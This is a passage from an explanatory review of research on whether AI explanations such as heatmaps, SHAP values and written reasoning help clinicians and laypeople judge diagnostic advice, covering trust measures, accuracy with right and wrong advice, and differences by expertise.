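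The reviewers also disagree about trust. Rosenbacke and colleagues record the X-ray study with 223 physicians as finding no effect on trust, while Jackson and colleagues count it among the four in which trust-related attitudes improved. Jackson and colleagues use a broader category that includes confidence and ratings of how useful the advice was.

In an earlier preprint of their review, Rosenbacke and colleagues wrote that explanations increased trust in 70% of the studies, but could also decrease it in two of those. The published version reports an increase in 5 of 10 studies and puts the two with varied results in a separate group. This regrouping could explain the fall from 70% to 50% without any change in the evidence.

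### What vote counting leaves out

All three reviews use vote counting, a method McKenzie and Brennan reject when it is based on statistical significance. A tally doesn't show how large any effect was. The neurosurgeon study, in which heatmaps added 0.8 points, would count the same as a study that found a gain of 8.

Vote counting can also hide a real benefit. Suppose explanations improve diagnoses slightly, and ten small studies each have a 30% chance of detecting the improvement. On average, three will report a benefit and seven will report no effect. Adding 90 more studies of the same size wouldn't help, because only about 30 of the 100 would report a benefit. A meta-analysis of the same 100 studies could easily detect the improvement, because it would combine their data.

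The method can also overstate the benefit of explanations. A team that tests several kinds of explanation on several outcomes has many chances to find a favourable result, and reviewers may then record the paper as positive. Teams are also more likely to publish encouraging results. The three tallies therefore don't give the odds that an explanation will help in a particular hospital.

Ud Din and colleagues say they couldn't pool their studies because the tasks, explanations and outcome measures differed too much. That is a fair reason to avoid a meta-analysis, but it is an equally good reason not to summarise the studies with percentages. They range from surgeons grading brain tumours to geneticists looking at photographs of faces, so a figure such as 68% reflects the mix of published papers more than any effect of explanations.

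Combining the reviews wouldn't solve the problem either. They share studies, including the neurosurgeon and X-ray papers, so a combined total would count some results twice.

### What a trust score measures

Researchers don't agree on how to define trust. *Exploring trust factors in AI-healthcare integration* (Mertz, Toskovich and colleagues, 2025) covers 40 studies of trust in medical AI. Only 15 defined trust, and no two used the same definition. Some defined it as a willingness to rely on a system, others as an attitude or as a relationship between people.

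The questionnaires also varied across the ten studies that Rosenbacke and colleagues reviewed, with different questions and scales of five, six, seven or ten points. The knee study used radiologists' confidence in their own reading as a sign of trust. The two are different, since a doctor can be confident in a diagnosis because she has ignored the AI.

Many studies collect opinions about explanations without measuring how they affect decisions. Ud Din and colleagues found that 21 of their 51 studies only had experts inspect the explanations or asked clinicians what they thought of them. In Jackson and colleagues' review, only 5 of 45 studies measured clinicians' attitudes, their acceptance of the advice and their performance. Without all three, it is hard to tell why an explanation succeeded or failed. If diagnoses don't improve, for example, doctors may have distrusted good advice or trusted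 bad advice.

A rise in trust would still be a useful sign if it usually came with better decisions. Seven of the studies on explanations in that review have a result for both trust-related attitudes and performance, which allows a rough check:

| | Performance better | No effect on performance | Performance worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust-related attitudes rose | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Unchanged | 1 | 2 | 0 |
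| Fell | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Trust and performance moved in the same direction, or both stayed the same, in only three of the seven studies. Trust rose and performance got worse in one study, of specialist optometrists who saw ambiguous AI outputs. Trust fell and performance improved in another, on screening for strep throat in remote consultations. Seven studies are too few to estimate how closely trust and performance are related, but they do show that neither can be used as a measure of the other. The count of studies in which trust rose may be too high, because it includes the neurosurgeon study, where trust rose before anybody had seen a heatmap.

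### When a fall in trust is a good result

Tallies of trust normally count a rise as a success and a fall as a failure, which makes sense only if the AI's advice is right.

None of the three falls in trust that Jackson and colleagues counted is clear evidence that explanations did harm. In two of the studies, one on suicide prevention and one on diagnosing COVID-19, clinicians' trust fell when the AI explained incorrect advice. The reviewers call this desirable because it may stop clinicians from accepting the advice. In the third study, on strep throat, trust fell but accuracy improved.

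Suppose a typing error doubles the invented patient's glucose result, and the model puts her risk at 52% instead of 15%. An explanation that lists glucose first, with its value, might lead her doctor to notice the mistake and disregard the prediction. The doctor would then score low on a trust questionnaire, and a reviewer might count that against the explanation.

Averaging over many cases can hide the same benefit. Suppose a model is right in 80 of 100 cases, and doctors who see only its predictions always rate their trust at 6 out of 10. The table shows how two kinds of explanation might change the ratings.

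| | Trust when the model is right (80 cases) | Trust when it is wrong (20 cases) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Explanation that exposes errors | 7 | 2 | 6 |
| Explanation that is merely persuasive | 7 | 7 | 7 |

A reviewer who looked only at average trust would record no effect for an explanation that exposes errors, even though it helps doctors tell good advice from bad. The same reviewer would record a rise in trust for a persuasive explanation, which makes doctors more likely to accept both good and bad advice.

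Jackson and colleagues recommend that researchers aim for appropriate trust instead of more trust. Researchers can test for it by including wrong advice and reporting trust separately for cases where the advice was right and cases where it was wrong. Rosenbacke and colleagues draw a similar conclusion but point out that none of the ten studies they reviewed tried to establish the right level of trust. For a well-validated model, that level depends partly on the doctor, since a specialist who is more accurate than the model has less reason to defer to it than a junior doctor does.

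In Jackson and colleagues' review, four of the five studies that compared experts with less experienced clinicians found that experts trusted AI less or thought it less helpful. Lower trust is sensible on average, since experts have less to gain from the advice. But an expert who distrusts every prediction equally will also reject the ones that would have corrected a mistake.

### What else drives clinicians' trust

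Explanations are only one reason clinicians trust a system. Tun, Abdul Rahman and colleagues (2025) reviewed research on the others in *Trust in Artificial Intelligence–Based Clinical Decision Support Systems Among Health Care Workers*. They searched PubMed, Scopus and Google Scholar for papers from January 2020 to November 2024, and kept 27 of 333 records. They sorted the findings into eight themes: transparency, training and familiarity, ease of use, clinical reliability, validation, ethical concerns such as legal liability, human-centred design, and control over the system.

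In one study, physicians and nurses at an American hospital trusted a sepsis warning system because they had watched it work over time and colleagues recommended it. They also wanted to know how its developers had built and tested it. In another study, 41 clinicians considered a model that helps choose drugs for type 2 diabetes. They compared its evidence with that from randomised trials and questioned whether insurance claims were good enough data to train it on. Intensive-care clinicians judged a tool for treating sepsis partly by the credibility of its developers.

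Most of these reasons are unrelated to explaining individual predictions. Even the theme of transparency covers more than explanations. Tun and colleagues list the black-box nature of AI as a barrier under this theme, but the factor they say builds trust is earlier use of the system and its validation in randomised trials. A hospital that took "transparency" to mean SHAP plots could therefore miss what the clinicians were asking for.

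The review by Tun and colleagues can't show which factors matter most for clinicians' trust. They report that researchers assessed trust through interviews in 19 of the 27 studies. That number may be too high, since it includes a study of 297 doctors and medical students that they also class as a quantitative survey. Interviews are good for finding out what clinicians care about, but clinicians may name reasons that sound respectable and leave out others, such as convenience. Tun and colleagues also treat trust as something to increase, and say little about whether the clinicians' trust was deserved.

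Jackson and colleagues describe two experiments in which clinicians accepted advice more often when they believed it came from a person instead of an AI. In another study, teaching mental health professionals about AI did not change their trust in it, so training alone may not be enough.

Performance figures changed trust in the neurosurgeon study. Jin and colleagues asked participants to rate their trust in the AI at three points, on a scale from −5 (total distrust) to 5 (total trust), and 29 gave all three ratings. They then added 5 to every rating, so the averages below are on a scale from 0 to 10.

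| When the neurosurgeons gave the rating | Average trust |
|---|---|
| Before learning anything about the AI | 5.3 |
| After seeing how accurate it was on test scans | 6.7 |
| After using it, with heatmaps, on 25 scans | 6.6 |

Participants' average trust in the AI rose after they saw its accuracy figures, and this rise was statistically significant. The later change, after they had seen the AI's answers and heatmaps, was not. Yet when asked why they would look at a heatmap, participants most often chose building and calibrating their trust in the AI. These results support the view that validation matters more than explanation, although the last rating reflects experience with the AI's answers as well as its heatmaps.

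The neurosurgeons' higher trust was reasonable, because the AI was more accurate than most of them. But that trust didn't help them with individual scans. A doctor who knows the AI was about 90% accurate on test scans can expect roughly one answer in ten to be wrong, but can't tell which one. The neurosurgeons still gave up eight correct decisions to agree with the AI.

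## Do explanations help clinicians when the model is right and when it is wrong?

An explanation that persuades doctors without helping them judge the advice will improve their diagnoses when the advice is right and worsen them when it is wrong. An average over all cases can hide this, so the most useful experiments include some wrong advice and report accuracy for right and wrong advice separately. In the neurosurgeon experiment, which did both, the heatmaps changed accuracy very little, whether the advice was right or wrong.

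### A gain with right advice and a loss with wrong advice

*AI Transparency Paradox*, by Khanna, Wang and colleagues, reports an experiment with 257 medical students at a Chinese teaching hospital. Each student read 15 real cases and gave probabilities for the diagnosis, first alone and then after seeing advice from GPT-4, an older OpenAI language model. Students earned more for more accurate probabilities. The team randomly assigned whether the advice named one diagnosis or gave probabilities, and whether it included an explanation.

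GPT-4 was right 73.4% of the time. Explanations raised the students' accuracy by 4.3 percentage points when the advice was right and lowered it by 4.6 points when it was wrong. The average effect over all cases is therefore

$$0.734\times4.3-0.266\times4.6\approx1.9\ \text{points}.$$

Khanna and colleagues give the net effect as 3.2 points, but that is the first term alone, before subtracting the loss.

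The average depends on how often the model is right. If that share is $a$, the gain and the loss cancel when $4.3a=4.6(1-a)$, which gives $a=4.6/8.9$, or about 52%. (The match with the invented patient's risk is a coincidence.)

| Share of advice that is right | Average effect of explanations on accuracy |
|---|---|
| 90% | +3.4 points |
| 73.4% | +1.9 points |
| 60% | +0.7 points |
| 52% | 0 |
| 40% | −1.0 point |

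The table is based on the assumption that students react to explanations in the same way however accurate the model is, but people who often see a model fail may start to doubt it. But a model can be right 80% of the time overall and only 40% for patients with an unusual form of a disease. Explanations like these would help most patients and harm that group, and a hospital that checked only the average would see a benefit.

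A positive average also doesn't show that the students got better at judging advice. If the advice was usually right, explanations could produce a positive average just by making students more willing to agree, and something close to that happened. According to the team's model of how the students updated their beliefs, they treated explained advice as 88% reliable when it was right and 79% reliable when it was wrong. The gap suggests that they had some sense of which advice was sound, but they overrated both kinds.

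Accuracy changed most among students who were unsure of the diagnosis beforehand, rising by 13.8 points when the advice was right and falling by 14.4 points when it was wrong. Confident students' accuracy hardly changed. Khanna and colleagues stress the harm to the unsure group, but if these figures, like the main ones, compare explained with unexplained advice, that group also gained most on average, by about 6.3 points.

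The team proposes showing an explanation only when the model's confidence is above a threshold, and calculates that this would be worth 25–40% more than always showing one. This follows from the break-even point, because it withholds explanations where the advice is most likely to be wrong. It works only if the model's confidence is well calibrated, so a hospital would have to validate the model first.

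### Marks and heatmaps on medical images

*Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2023), which two of the reviews counted differently, used only correct advice. It can therefore measure how much explanations help when the model is right, but not how much they harm when it is wrong. Each doctor diagnosed eight chest X-rays, and the advice came with or without marks showing where the disease was visible.

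The team dropped two X-rays from the analysis, one because it was normal, with nothing to mark, and the other because of a technical fault. On the remaining six, the marks improved the accuracy of the 117 non-radiologists by 5.66% and of the 106 radiologists by 3.41%. Only the non-radiologists' gain was statistically significant. This is weak evidence that the groups differ, because the radiologists' gain could be real but too small for the study to detect. On the hardest X-ray, the marks seemed to help radiologists too. With marks, the non-radiologists did about as well as the radiologists.

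Jabbour and colleagues tested both good and bad AI advice in a randomised study published in JAMA in 2023. MDedge, a medical news site, reports that 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states took part. Of these, 226 saw AI predictions with explanations and 231 saw predictions alone. Each read nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. The explanations were heatmaps laid over the chest X-rays, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*.

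Some of the predictions came from a standard model and others from a systematically biased one, meaning a model that consistently misdiagnoses certain kinds of patient. The trade publication Healthcare Dive reports these changes from the clinicians' accuracy without AI:

| | Prediction alone | Prediction and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | about −9 points |

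The heatmaps did not make the biased model's advice more harmful, as the written explanations did for the medical students. But they recovered only 2.3 of the 11.3 lost points, and this improvement was not statistically significant. The biased predictions hurt clinicians' performance almost four times as much as the standard ones helped it. If a model gave biased advice for about a fifth of patients and standard advice for the rest, the clinicians' gain from unexplained predictions would disappear. About two-thirds of the participants did not know that models could be systematically biased, so many had no reason to look for bias in a heatmap.

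Ud Din and colleagues describe a mammography experiment in which 92 radiologists made 2,760 decisions. Heatmaps again did not reduce their over-reliance on incorrect suggestions, whether shown alone or with numerical details. The researchers had designed these explanations by hand, so a poor explanation algorithm can't account for this result.

One possible reason is that doctors don't look harder at an explanation when they most need it. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues recorded the gaze of 19 intensive-care doctors in a hospital simulation suite. The doctors chose a prescription, saw the AI's recommendation, which was sometimes unsafe, and then chose again. They paid no more attention to the explanation when the advice was unsafe than when it was safe. There was also no clear relation between how much they looked at the explanations and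 how useful they said they were.

### Cases that are hard for both the model and the doctor

Doctors often do badly on cases where the model is wrong, and an experiment by Solomon, Jalilian and colleagues (2024), in *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology*, shows why the wrong advice may not be the cause. They asked 69 physicians, 25 of them radiologists, to diagnose 12 chest X-rays each. The AI's diagnosis was right for two-thirds of the X-rays. Every physician worked under four conditions: no AI, the AI's diagnosis alone, the diagnosis with a heatmap, and the diagnosis with four X-rays of patients who had that disease.

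| Help given | Physicians' accuracy, AI right | Physicians' accuracy, AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 24% |
| AI's diagnosis | 64% | 27% |
| Diagnosis and heatmap | 65% | 25% |
| Diagnosis and four similar cases | 69% | 27% |

Solomon and colleagues conclude that the physicians trusted the AI too much. However, physicians who saw no AI diagnosis got only 24% of the second group of X-rays right. The X-rays the model got wrong were also hard for people, and the wrong advice doesn't seem to have made the physicians any worse at reading them. Without the group that had no AI for comparison, the fall in accuracy from 64% to 27% would look like severe automation bias.

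When the AI was right, the example cases came out five points ahead of the bare diagnosis, but this could easily be chance because the confidence intervals extend about 12 points either side of each figure in that column. When the AI was wrong, the four examples showed a disease the patient didn't have. Physicians could have noticed the mismatch, but there is no sign in the results that they did. The problem isn't limited to heatmaps, since Ud Din and colleagues describe a study of six clinicians in which prototypes and concept scores raised confidence in a model's wrong predictions as well as its right ones.

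Some comparisons favour explanations. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* (2024), radiologists looked for lung lesions on 50 chest X-rays. Those who saw heatmaps had a balanced accuracy of 83.8%, compared with 79.1% for those who saw only the AI's output, a statistically significant difference. Both groups detected disease at the same rate, 90.4%. If that rate is sensitivity, the whole gain came from fewer false alarms, with a specificity of about 77% with heatmaps and 68% without. Heatmaps could plausibly have this effect because a radiologist who sees that the AI is reacting to a rib, for example, can dismiss the warning quickly.

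The kind of explanation may matter as well. Kraft, Theissler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics*, describe a 2024 experiment by Prinster and colleagues with radiologists reading X-rays. Some received local explanations, which pointed to features of the patient's image, while others received global ones, which compared the image with a typical example of the disease. The local explanations made the radiologists more accurate and more receptive to the AI's advice, largely without their noticing. Being more receptive helps only when the advice is right, and radiologists who don't notice the influence can't correct for it.

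### Written explanations

*Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) compared written explanations with heatmaps in a study of 85 doctors and medical students who had learned to read chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. Each participant judged 80 X-rays, 20 in each of four conditions: the AI's suggestion alone, with a Grad-CAM heatmap, with a written explanation, and with both. The AI named one finding, such as pneumonia, and the participant decided whether it was absent, possibly present or definitely present. The team selected cases so that the AI was right 70% of the time.

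Across all cases, accuracy did not differ significantly between the four conditions. But when the AI was wrong, participants who had only the written explanation were 6.2 points less accurate than those with a heatmap and 7.3 points less accurate than those with both. They also agreed with the AI more often, 67.3% of the time compared with an average of 63.8% for the other kinds of explanation.

Three radiologists had rated how medically correct each explanation was. Medical correctness differs from faithfulness, because an explanation can describe an X-ray correctly without reflecting what the model computed. A medically correct explanation can also accompany a wrong diagnosis. In one example, the AI wrongly suggested bleeding in the lungs, and participants accepted the suggestion because the explanation was good. In another, it wrongly suggested atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung,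 and a poor explanation helped participants spot the error.

The same pattern held more generally. When good explanations came with right advice and poor ones with wrong advice, combining text and a heatmap improved accuracy over no explanation (by 6.3 points in one passage of the paper and 4.3 in another). When the pairing was reversed, heatmaps lowered accuracy by 4.9 points. An explanation can therefore help a doctor catch an error if the model explains its errors badly. Khanna and colleagues suggest that people tend to explain correct answers more richly than wrong ones, whereas GPT-4's explanations were about equally rich for both.

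Participants in the X-ray experiment liked the written explanations most and the heatmaps least. They thought the AI with heatmaps was 17% less accurate than the AI with text, though all four conditions used the same classifier. When the AI was wrong, however, the written explanations led to more mistakes than the heatmaps did, so doctors' preferences may be a poor basis for a hospital's choice between the two.

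*A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis* (Wagner and Schlippe, 2026) found a similar gap between what physicians prefer and what is safe. In its survey of 33 physicians, 88% agreed that it was important for AI to explain a diagnosis, and participants gave the highest ratings to a written report with a box around the abnormality. Half of the participants trusted false diagnoses across the kinds of explanation tested. The survey doesn't show how many would have trusted the same diagnoses without an explanation.

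The strongest evidence for written explanations comes from *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026). In this study, 101 American radiologists diagnosed 20 published cases, each with a short description and a CT or MRI image. One group had no AI. The other three each saw GPT-4's output in a different format: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with reasons, or step-by-step reasoning towards a single diagnosis.

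Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 points more accurate than those without AI, 9.7 points more accurate than those who saw the list, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw the plain diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists identify and correct the model's errors, but their data on how often radiologists followed the AI only partly support this.

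| GPT-4's output | GPT-4's own accuracy | Followed when diagnosis and explanation were right | Followed when both were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis, little or no explanation | 75% | 90.1% | 30.6% |
| Five possible diagnoses | 65% for the first on the list | 87.7% | 80.0% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 90.8% | 30.4% |

Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning were far less likely to follow a wrong diagnosis than those who saw the list, but about as likely as those who saw the plain diagnosis. The reasoning and plain-diagnosis groups each followed wrong advice about 30% of the time. When GPT-4 reached the right diagnosis by reasoning that contained errors, 94% of radiologists' answers still matched it. Radiologists who were checking each step should have hesitated more in those cases.

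Part of the 7.2-point advantage probably came from the AI being right more often. Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step raised its accuracy from 75% to 80%, which could account for up to 5 of the points. The step-by-step group still did better after the team adjusted for whether the AI's diagnosis and explanation were correct. It had no significant advantage on the cases where all three formats were equally right or equally wrong, but that comparison leaves out many of the cases where the AI's help mattered most.

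The result for the list is a problem for designers who want to show doctors several possible diagnoses. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that radiologists stop considering other diagnoses because a list of five looks complete. A list ranked by likelihood also puts one answer first, unlike the "judicial" displays, which show evidence for two opposing diagnoses. In this experiment, GPT-4 alone was more accurate than any group of radiologists, so the main loss of accuracy came from doctors overruling a model that was usually right.

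### Estimates that are only partly wrong

Some models predict a number, which is rarely exactly right or completely wrong. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) asked nine sonographers and one obstetric registrar to estimate the age of a fetus by eye from ultrasound images. Clinicians normally calculate this from measurements, so the task was unfamiliar. Each participant judged 65 images alone, then 65 with the model's estimate, then 65 with both the estimate and an explanation. The explanations showed the parts of earlier images that the model, a prototype network, had matched to the new image to make its estimate.

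| | Average error |
|---|---|
| Clinicians alone | 23.5 days |
| Clinicians with the model's estimate | 15.7 days |
| Clinicians with the estimate and an explanation | 14.3 days |
| Model alone | 9.4 days |

The model's estimate greatly improved the clinicians' performance, but the further improvement of 1.4 days with explanations was not statistically significant. Even with explanations, the clinicians did worse than the model alone.

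Nicolson and colleagues counted reliance as appropriate if participants relied on the model when its estimate was closer to the truth than their own, and didn't when it was further away. Reliance was appropriate for 65.8% of images without explanations and 69.2% with them, which was not a significant change. With explanations, participants ignored a better estimate from the model about twice as often as they relied on a worse one.

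Participants reacted very differently to the explanations, which the averages don't show. One agreed with the model on 49% of images before seeing explanations and on 98% afterwards, while another went from 97% to 69%. Some participants became more accurate with explanations and some less, and those who said the explanations had helped were generally the ones who improved. The study had only ten participants, so this may not hold elsewhere, but it suggests that an average effect near zero can combine benefits for some clinicians with harm to others. Participants became slightly more confident in their answers with explanations but didn't trust the model more. After the study, they were less comfortable with using such software in their own practice.

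Kraft and colleagues found a clearer benefit in sleep medicine. Eight professional scorers marked arousals (brief disruptions of sleep) in overnight recordings of brain waves and other signals. They worked alone, with AI that only marked the arousals, or with a transparent version that also showed the model's confidence, the threshold it applied and the signals that had contributed most. In some sessions, scorers saw the AI's marks from the start, while in others they finished their own work first and used the AI as a final check.

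When scorers used the AI as a final check, the transparent version improved their detection of individual arousals by a median of about 30% over the black-box version. The team measured detection against the clinical standard it had used to train the AI, so part of the gain may come from scorers simply agreeing with the AI more often. The confidence figures may also have contributed as much to the gain as the attributions. Seven of the eight scorers would have adopted the system with minor changes or none, but checking took longer, and most preferred to have the AI's help from the start.

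It is still unclear when clinicians should receive advice from a model. Results from the sleep study favour giving it as a final check, but the anaesthesia clinicians in the ORACLE trial stuck to the predictions they had already made. Spitzer and colleagues cite research on diagnostic software in which suggestions helped doctors who had not yet formed a hypothesis but did little for those who had. A sleep scorer reviewing hundreds of brief events may correct a few of them more readily than a doctor gives up a diagnosis.

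### Junior and experienced clinicians

Junior doctors have more to gain from a good model but may be less able to notice when it fails. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time, a junior doctor 60% and a specialist 90%. If an explanation only persades doctors, so that each copies the model in one extra case out of ten whether or not it is right, the junior's accuracy rises by 2 percentage points and the specialist's falls by 1.

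Gaube and colleagues found a clearer gain among doctors without specialist training in reading X-rays. The medical students who were least sure of a diagnosis gained and lost the most. Solomon and colleagues found that the similar X-rays helped most when physicians had been practising for less than 11 years. When the AI was right, about 70% of these physicians' diagnoses with this help were correct, compared with 65% for more experienced physicians. That difference is small relative to the uncertainty in a study of 69 people.

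Other results don't fit this pattern. Step-by-step reasoning also helped the radiologists in the GPT-4 experiment on cases from their own specialty, where they were 13 points more accurate than specialists without AI. In *Clinical usability of an explainable AI decision support tool* (2026), ten lung cancer specialists and ten other doctors predicted how patients would respond to treatment, before and after seeing a model's prediction with SHAP values. The specialists' sensitivity rose from 68% to 83%, and the others' from 77% to 90%. This is evidence that specialists can benefit from a model, but the doctors saw the prediction and the SHAP values together, so the study didn't isolate the effect of the explanation.

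Two experiments tested whether clinicians' experience was linked to how much they benefited from explanations. Chanda and colleagues found no link among dermatologists. Nicolson and colleagues found that neither age nor clinical experience predicted who would improve, but their study was too small to detect anything but a strong link. In the spine X-ray experiment, which used similar past cases as explanations, specialists improved and trainees did not, the opposite of what we would expect if explanations helped less experienced clinicians most. Reading an explanation critically also takes knowledge, and a trainee may miss an important difference between a past case and the current one.

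A hospital therefore can't assume that explanations are safe for specialists or most useful to juniors. It could test its doctors on cases where some of the model's predictions are deliberately wrong. If junior doctors followed more of the wrong advice when they saw explanations, the hospital could show them only the prediction and ask a senior doctor to check uncertain cases.

### Heatmaps in an emergency department

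Most of these experiments used past cases, and participants knew they were being tested. Ud Din and colleagues found that only four of 51 studies tried explanations in real or near-real care. In one, clinicians used an explainable system to grade the narrowing of neck arteries on ultrasound, and their grading improved significantly across three centres.

In Carlile and colleagues' 2020 emergency department study, the 45 physicians did not change their diagnoses after seeing an AI system's predictions and heatmaps for covid-19 pneumonia on chest X-rays. Ud Din and colleagues describe the system as highly accurate.

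The heatmaps may not be to blame. Emergency physicians can also examine the patient, ask about symptoms and measure oxygen levels, so a correct reading of the X-ray may only have confirmed what they already thought. The physicians who graded neck arteries depended on the images themselves, so advice about an image could more easily change their answer. If the emergency physicians relied mainly on other evidence, wrong predictions would have done little harm either. Their equivalents of the medical students' 4.3-point gain and 4.6-point loss would then both be close to zero.

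## How explanations affect patients and other laypeople

A person who photographs a mole and asks an app about it has much less information than an emergency physician who can examine the patient. Many patients now consult AI before they see a doctor. Atak and Karadeniz (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in acne vulgaris patients*, surveyed 123 people with acne and found that 45.5% had used AI tools for general health purposes before consulting a physician.

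### Putting a prediction into plain language

Hospital staff found SHAP plots hard to read, so the invented patient is unlikely to get much from shares of 26, 11 and 5 points. She needs to know what her 52% means, why it is high and what happens next. The clinic could state the risk as a frequency, meaning a count of people out of 100, and give the reasons in ordinary sentences:

> Out of 100 people with results like yours, about 52 have type 2 diabetes and 48 do not. Out of 100 people who come here for a check-up, about 10 have it. Your fasting blood sugar is the main reason your figure is higher, and your weight and age also raise it. This is only an estimate. A blood test will show whether you have diabetes. If you ate breakfast before your last test, it would help us to know, because that could make the figure too high.

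The frequency makes clear what the 52% is a percentage of. Without it, the patient might think the figure measures how severe her diabetes is. Mentioning the 48 people without diabetes also makes the figure harder to mistake for a diagnosis. But the wording helps only if the model is well calibrated.

This version leaves out the points for each input because the patient could easily conclude that losing weight would take 11 points off her risk. It also leaves out the model's uncertainty, which the clinic could show by writing "between 41 and 63" instead of "about 52".

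An app for skin conditions can show photographs for users to compare with their own skin. If the app searches only images of the condition it has already predicted, the matches will seem to support the prediction whether or not it is right. But if it shows images of several possible conditions, users have to choose between them.

### Laypeople judging moles

The best evidence on laypeople comes from *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a preprint whose final version appeared in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026. In the study, 623 people without medical training tried to tell melanomas from ordinary moles. After a short lesson on the warning signs, each person judged 12 photographs, with and without help from a model that was right about ten and wrong about two.

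The team randomly assigned each participant to one of four kinds of support. Some saw only the model's prediction and confidence. Others also saw a heatmap, three similar photographs with the predicted diagnosis, or reasons written by GPT-4V, an older OpenAI model.

GPT-4V received the photograph and the other model's diagnosis, and was told to explain that diagnosis briefly to a layperson and list only signs it was certain of. Its explanations therefore couldn't reflect how the other model had reached the diagnosis, and it had to justify wrong diagnoses as well as right ones.

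Average accuracy rose from 69.7% to 75.8% with support of any kind. Nearly all of the gain came from ordinary moles, where accuracy rose by 11.1 points. On melanomas it rose by 0.5 points, which could easily be chance. The model prevented some false alarms but did little to help people recognise cancer.

The table shows how far accuracy changed from what participants achieved without AI, in percentage points.

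| Support | Advice right | Advice wrong | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heatmap | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar photographs | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written reasons | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Written reasons helped most when the advice was right and hurt most when it was wrong. Neither difference from the bare prediction was statistically significant by itself, but the gap between the effects of right and wrong advice was 11.3 points wider with written reasons, a significant difference (p = 0.032). Explanations that are merely persuasive would produce this pattern. By the break-even calculation used for the medical students, adding reasons would raise average accuracy if the model was right more than about 58% of the time.

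Written reasons could persuade even when they were poor. Three dermatologists rated how correct and informative each explanation was. When the model was right, poor written reasons raised accuracy by 9 to 12 points more than poor heatmaps or poorly chosen photographs did.

In one case, the model wrongly classified an atypical mole as melanoma, and GPT-4V wrote that "the shape of one half does not match the other half". The remark was plausible because atypical moles are often lopsided, but a dermatologist would know that this doesn't prove a mole is melanoma. When the advice was wrong, written explanations also weakened the link between how confident laypeople were and how often they were right.

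Xu and colleagues recommend that tools for the public show how uncertain the AI is and present its output as preliminary. They also suggest showing similar photographs instead of written reasons, because comparing pictures takes more active effort. Their results only partly support this suggestion. When the AI's advice was wrong, similar photographs did less harm than written reasons but slightly more than the prediction alone.

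### Physicians and medical students naming skin diseases

In a second experiment, 153 primary care physicians with an average of six years' experience did a much harder task. They saw a photograph, without any medical history, and typed in up to three possible diagnoses. Most cases were one of four conditions, including Lyme disease and atopic dermatitis (a common form of eczema). The physicians' results are not directly comparable with the laypeople's, because guessing would be right about half the time on the laypeople's mole task but almost never on this one.

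The physicians' first diagnosis was right 11.5% of the time without AI and about 33% with it. The AI's prediction alone raised accuracy most, by 25.8 percentage points, followed by heatmaps (21.6), similar photographs (21.0) and written reasons (17.7). The 8-point difference between the prediction alone and written reasons was not significant. When any of the three diagnoses could count as correct, heatmaps raised accuracy most, by 48.8 points, compared with 45.0 for the prediction alone and 36.9 for written reasons, which again had the smallest gain.

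The model's advice was also more accurate than usual, because the team selected photographs so that the model was right about 79% of the time. Its balanced accuracy on the four main conditions was only 48%.

Wrong AI advice hardly changed the physicians' accuracy, whichever kind of support they had. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the physicians' expertise, and *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from the lead author's department, Columbia DBMI, describes expertise as a "firewall". A simpler explanation is that the physicians' accuracy was already so low that it had little room to fall. A physician who would have been wrong anyway can switch to the AI's wrong answer without lowering the score, so the results can't show how often physicians resisted bad advice and how often they swapped one mistake for another.

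The team also gave the same task to 320 medical students to compare levels of training. It classed participants as deferential if they were right only on images that the AI got right. The share of deferential participants was about 7 percentage points higher among students than among physicians, and about 7 points lower among participants who knew more about skin disease. Both differences were significant.

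This measure mixes deference with lack of skill. Someone who can't recognise a disease will usually get it wrong when the AI does, even if they ignore the AI. The same problem affects the finding that deferential laypeople were less accurate before they saw any advice (65.8%, compared with 72.5% for the others). It is plausible that people who know less lean more on the AI, as the unsure medical students did in Khanna and colleagues' experiment, but this measure exaggerates the evidence for it.

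Physicians' confidence rose significantly only with heatmaps (by 2.8 points) and written reasons (by 3.5 points), even though both improved the first diagnosis less than the bare prediction did. However, confidence was also more strongly correlated with accuracy when physicians read written reasons (0.49) than when they had no AI (0.08). This could help a physician decide which patients to refer to a dermatologist, but the result comes from at most 40 physicians.

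The team had also trained its models to work about equally well on light and dark skin. With the models' help, the difference in accuracy between light and dark skin fell from 3.3 to 1.7 points among laypeople and from 4.6 to 2.9 among physicians, though the physicians' difference was not significant even before they had help.

### Seeing the advice before or after judging

In both experiments, half of the groups recorded a judgment before they saw the AI's advice. The other half saw the advice together with the photograph, answered, and then reconsidered with the advice hidden. The order did not significantly affect final accuracy for laypeople or physicians.

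People may have deferred more when the advice came first. With that order, the share of deferential participants was 8.4 percentage points higher on average among laypeople and 19 points higher among physicians given written reasons. Neither increase was statistically significant after the team adjusted for age, experience and other factors, and only about 19 physicians saw each combination of support and order. Columbia DBMI reports "particularly strong deference" among these physicians, a stronger claim than the preprint's statistics justify.

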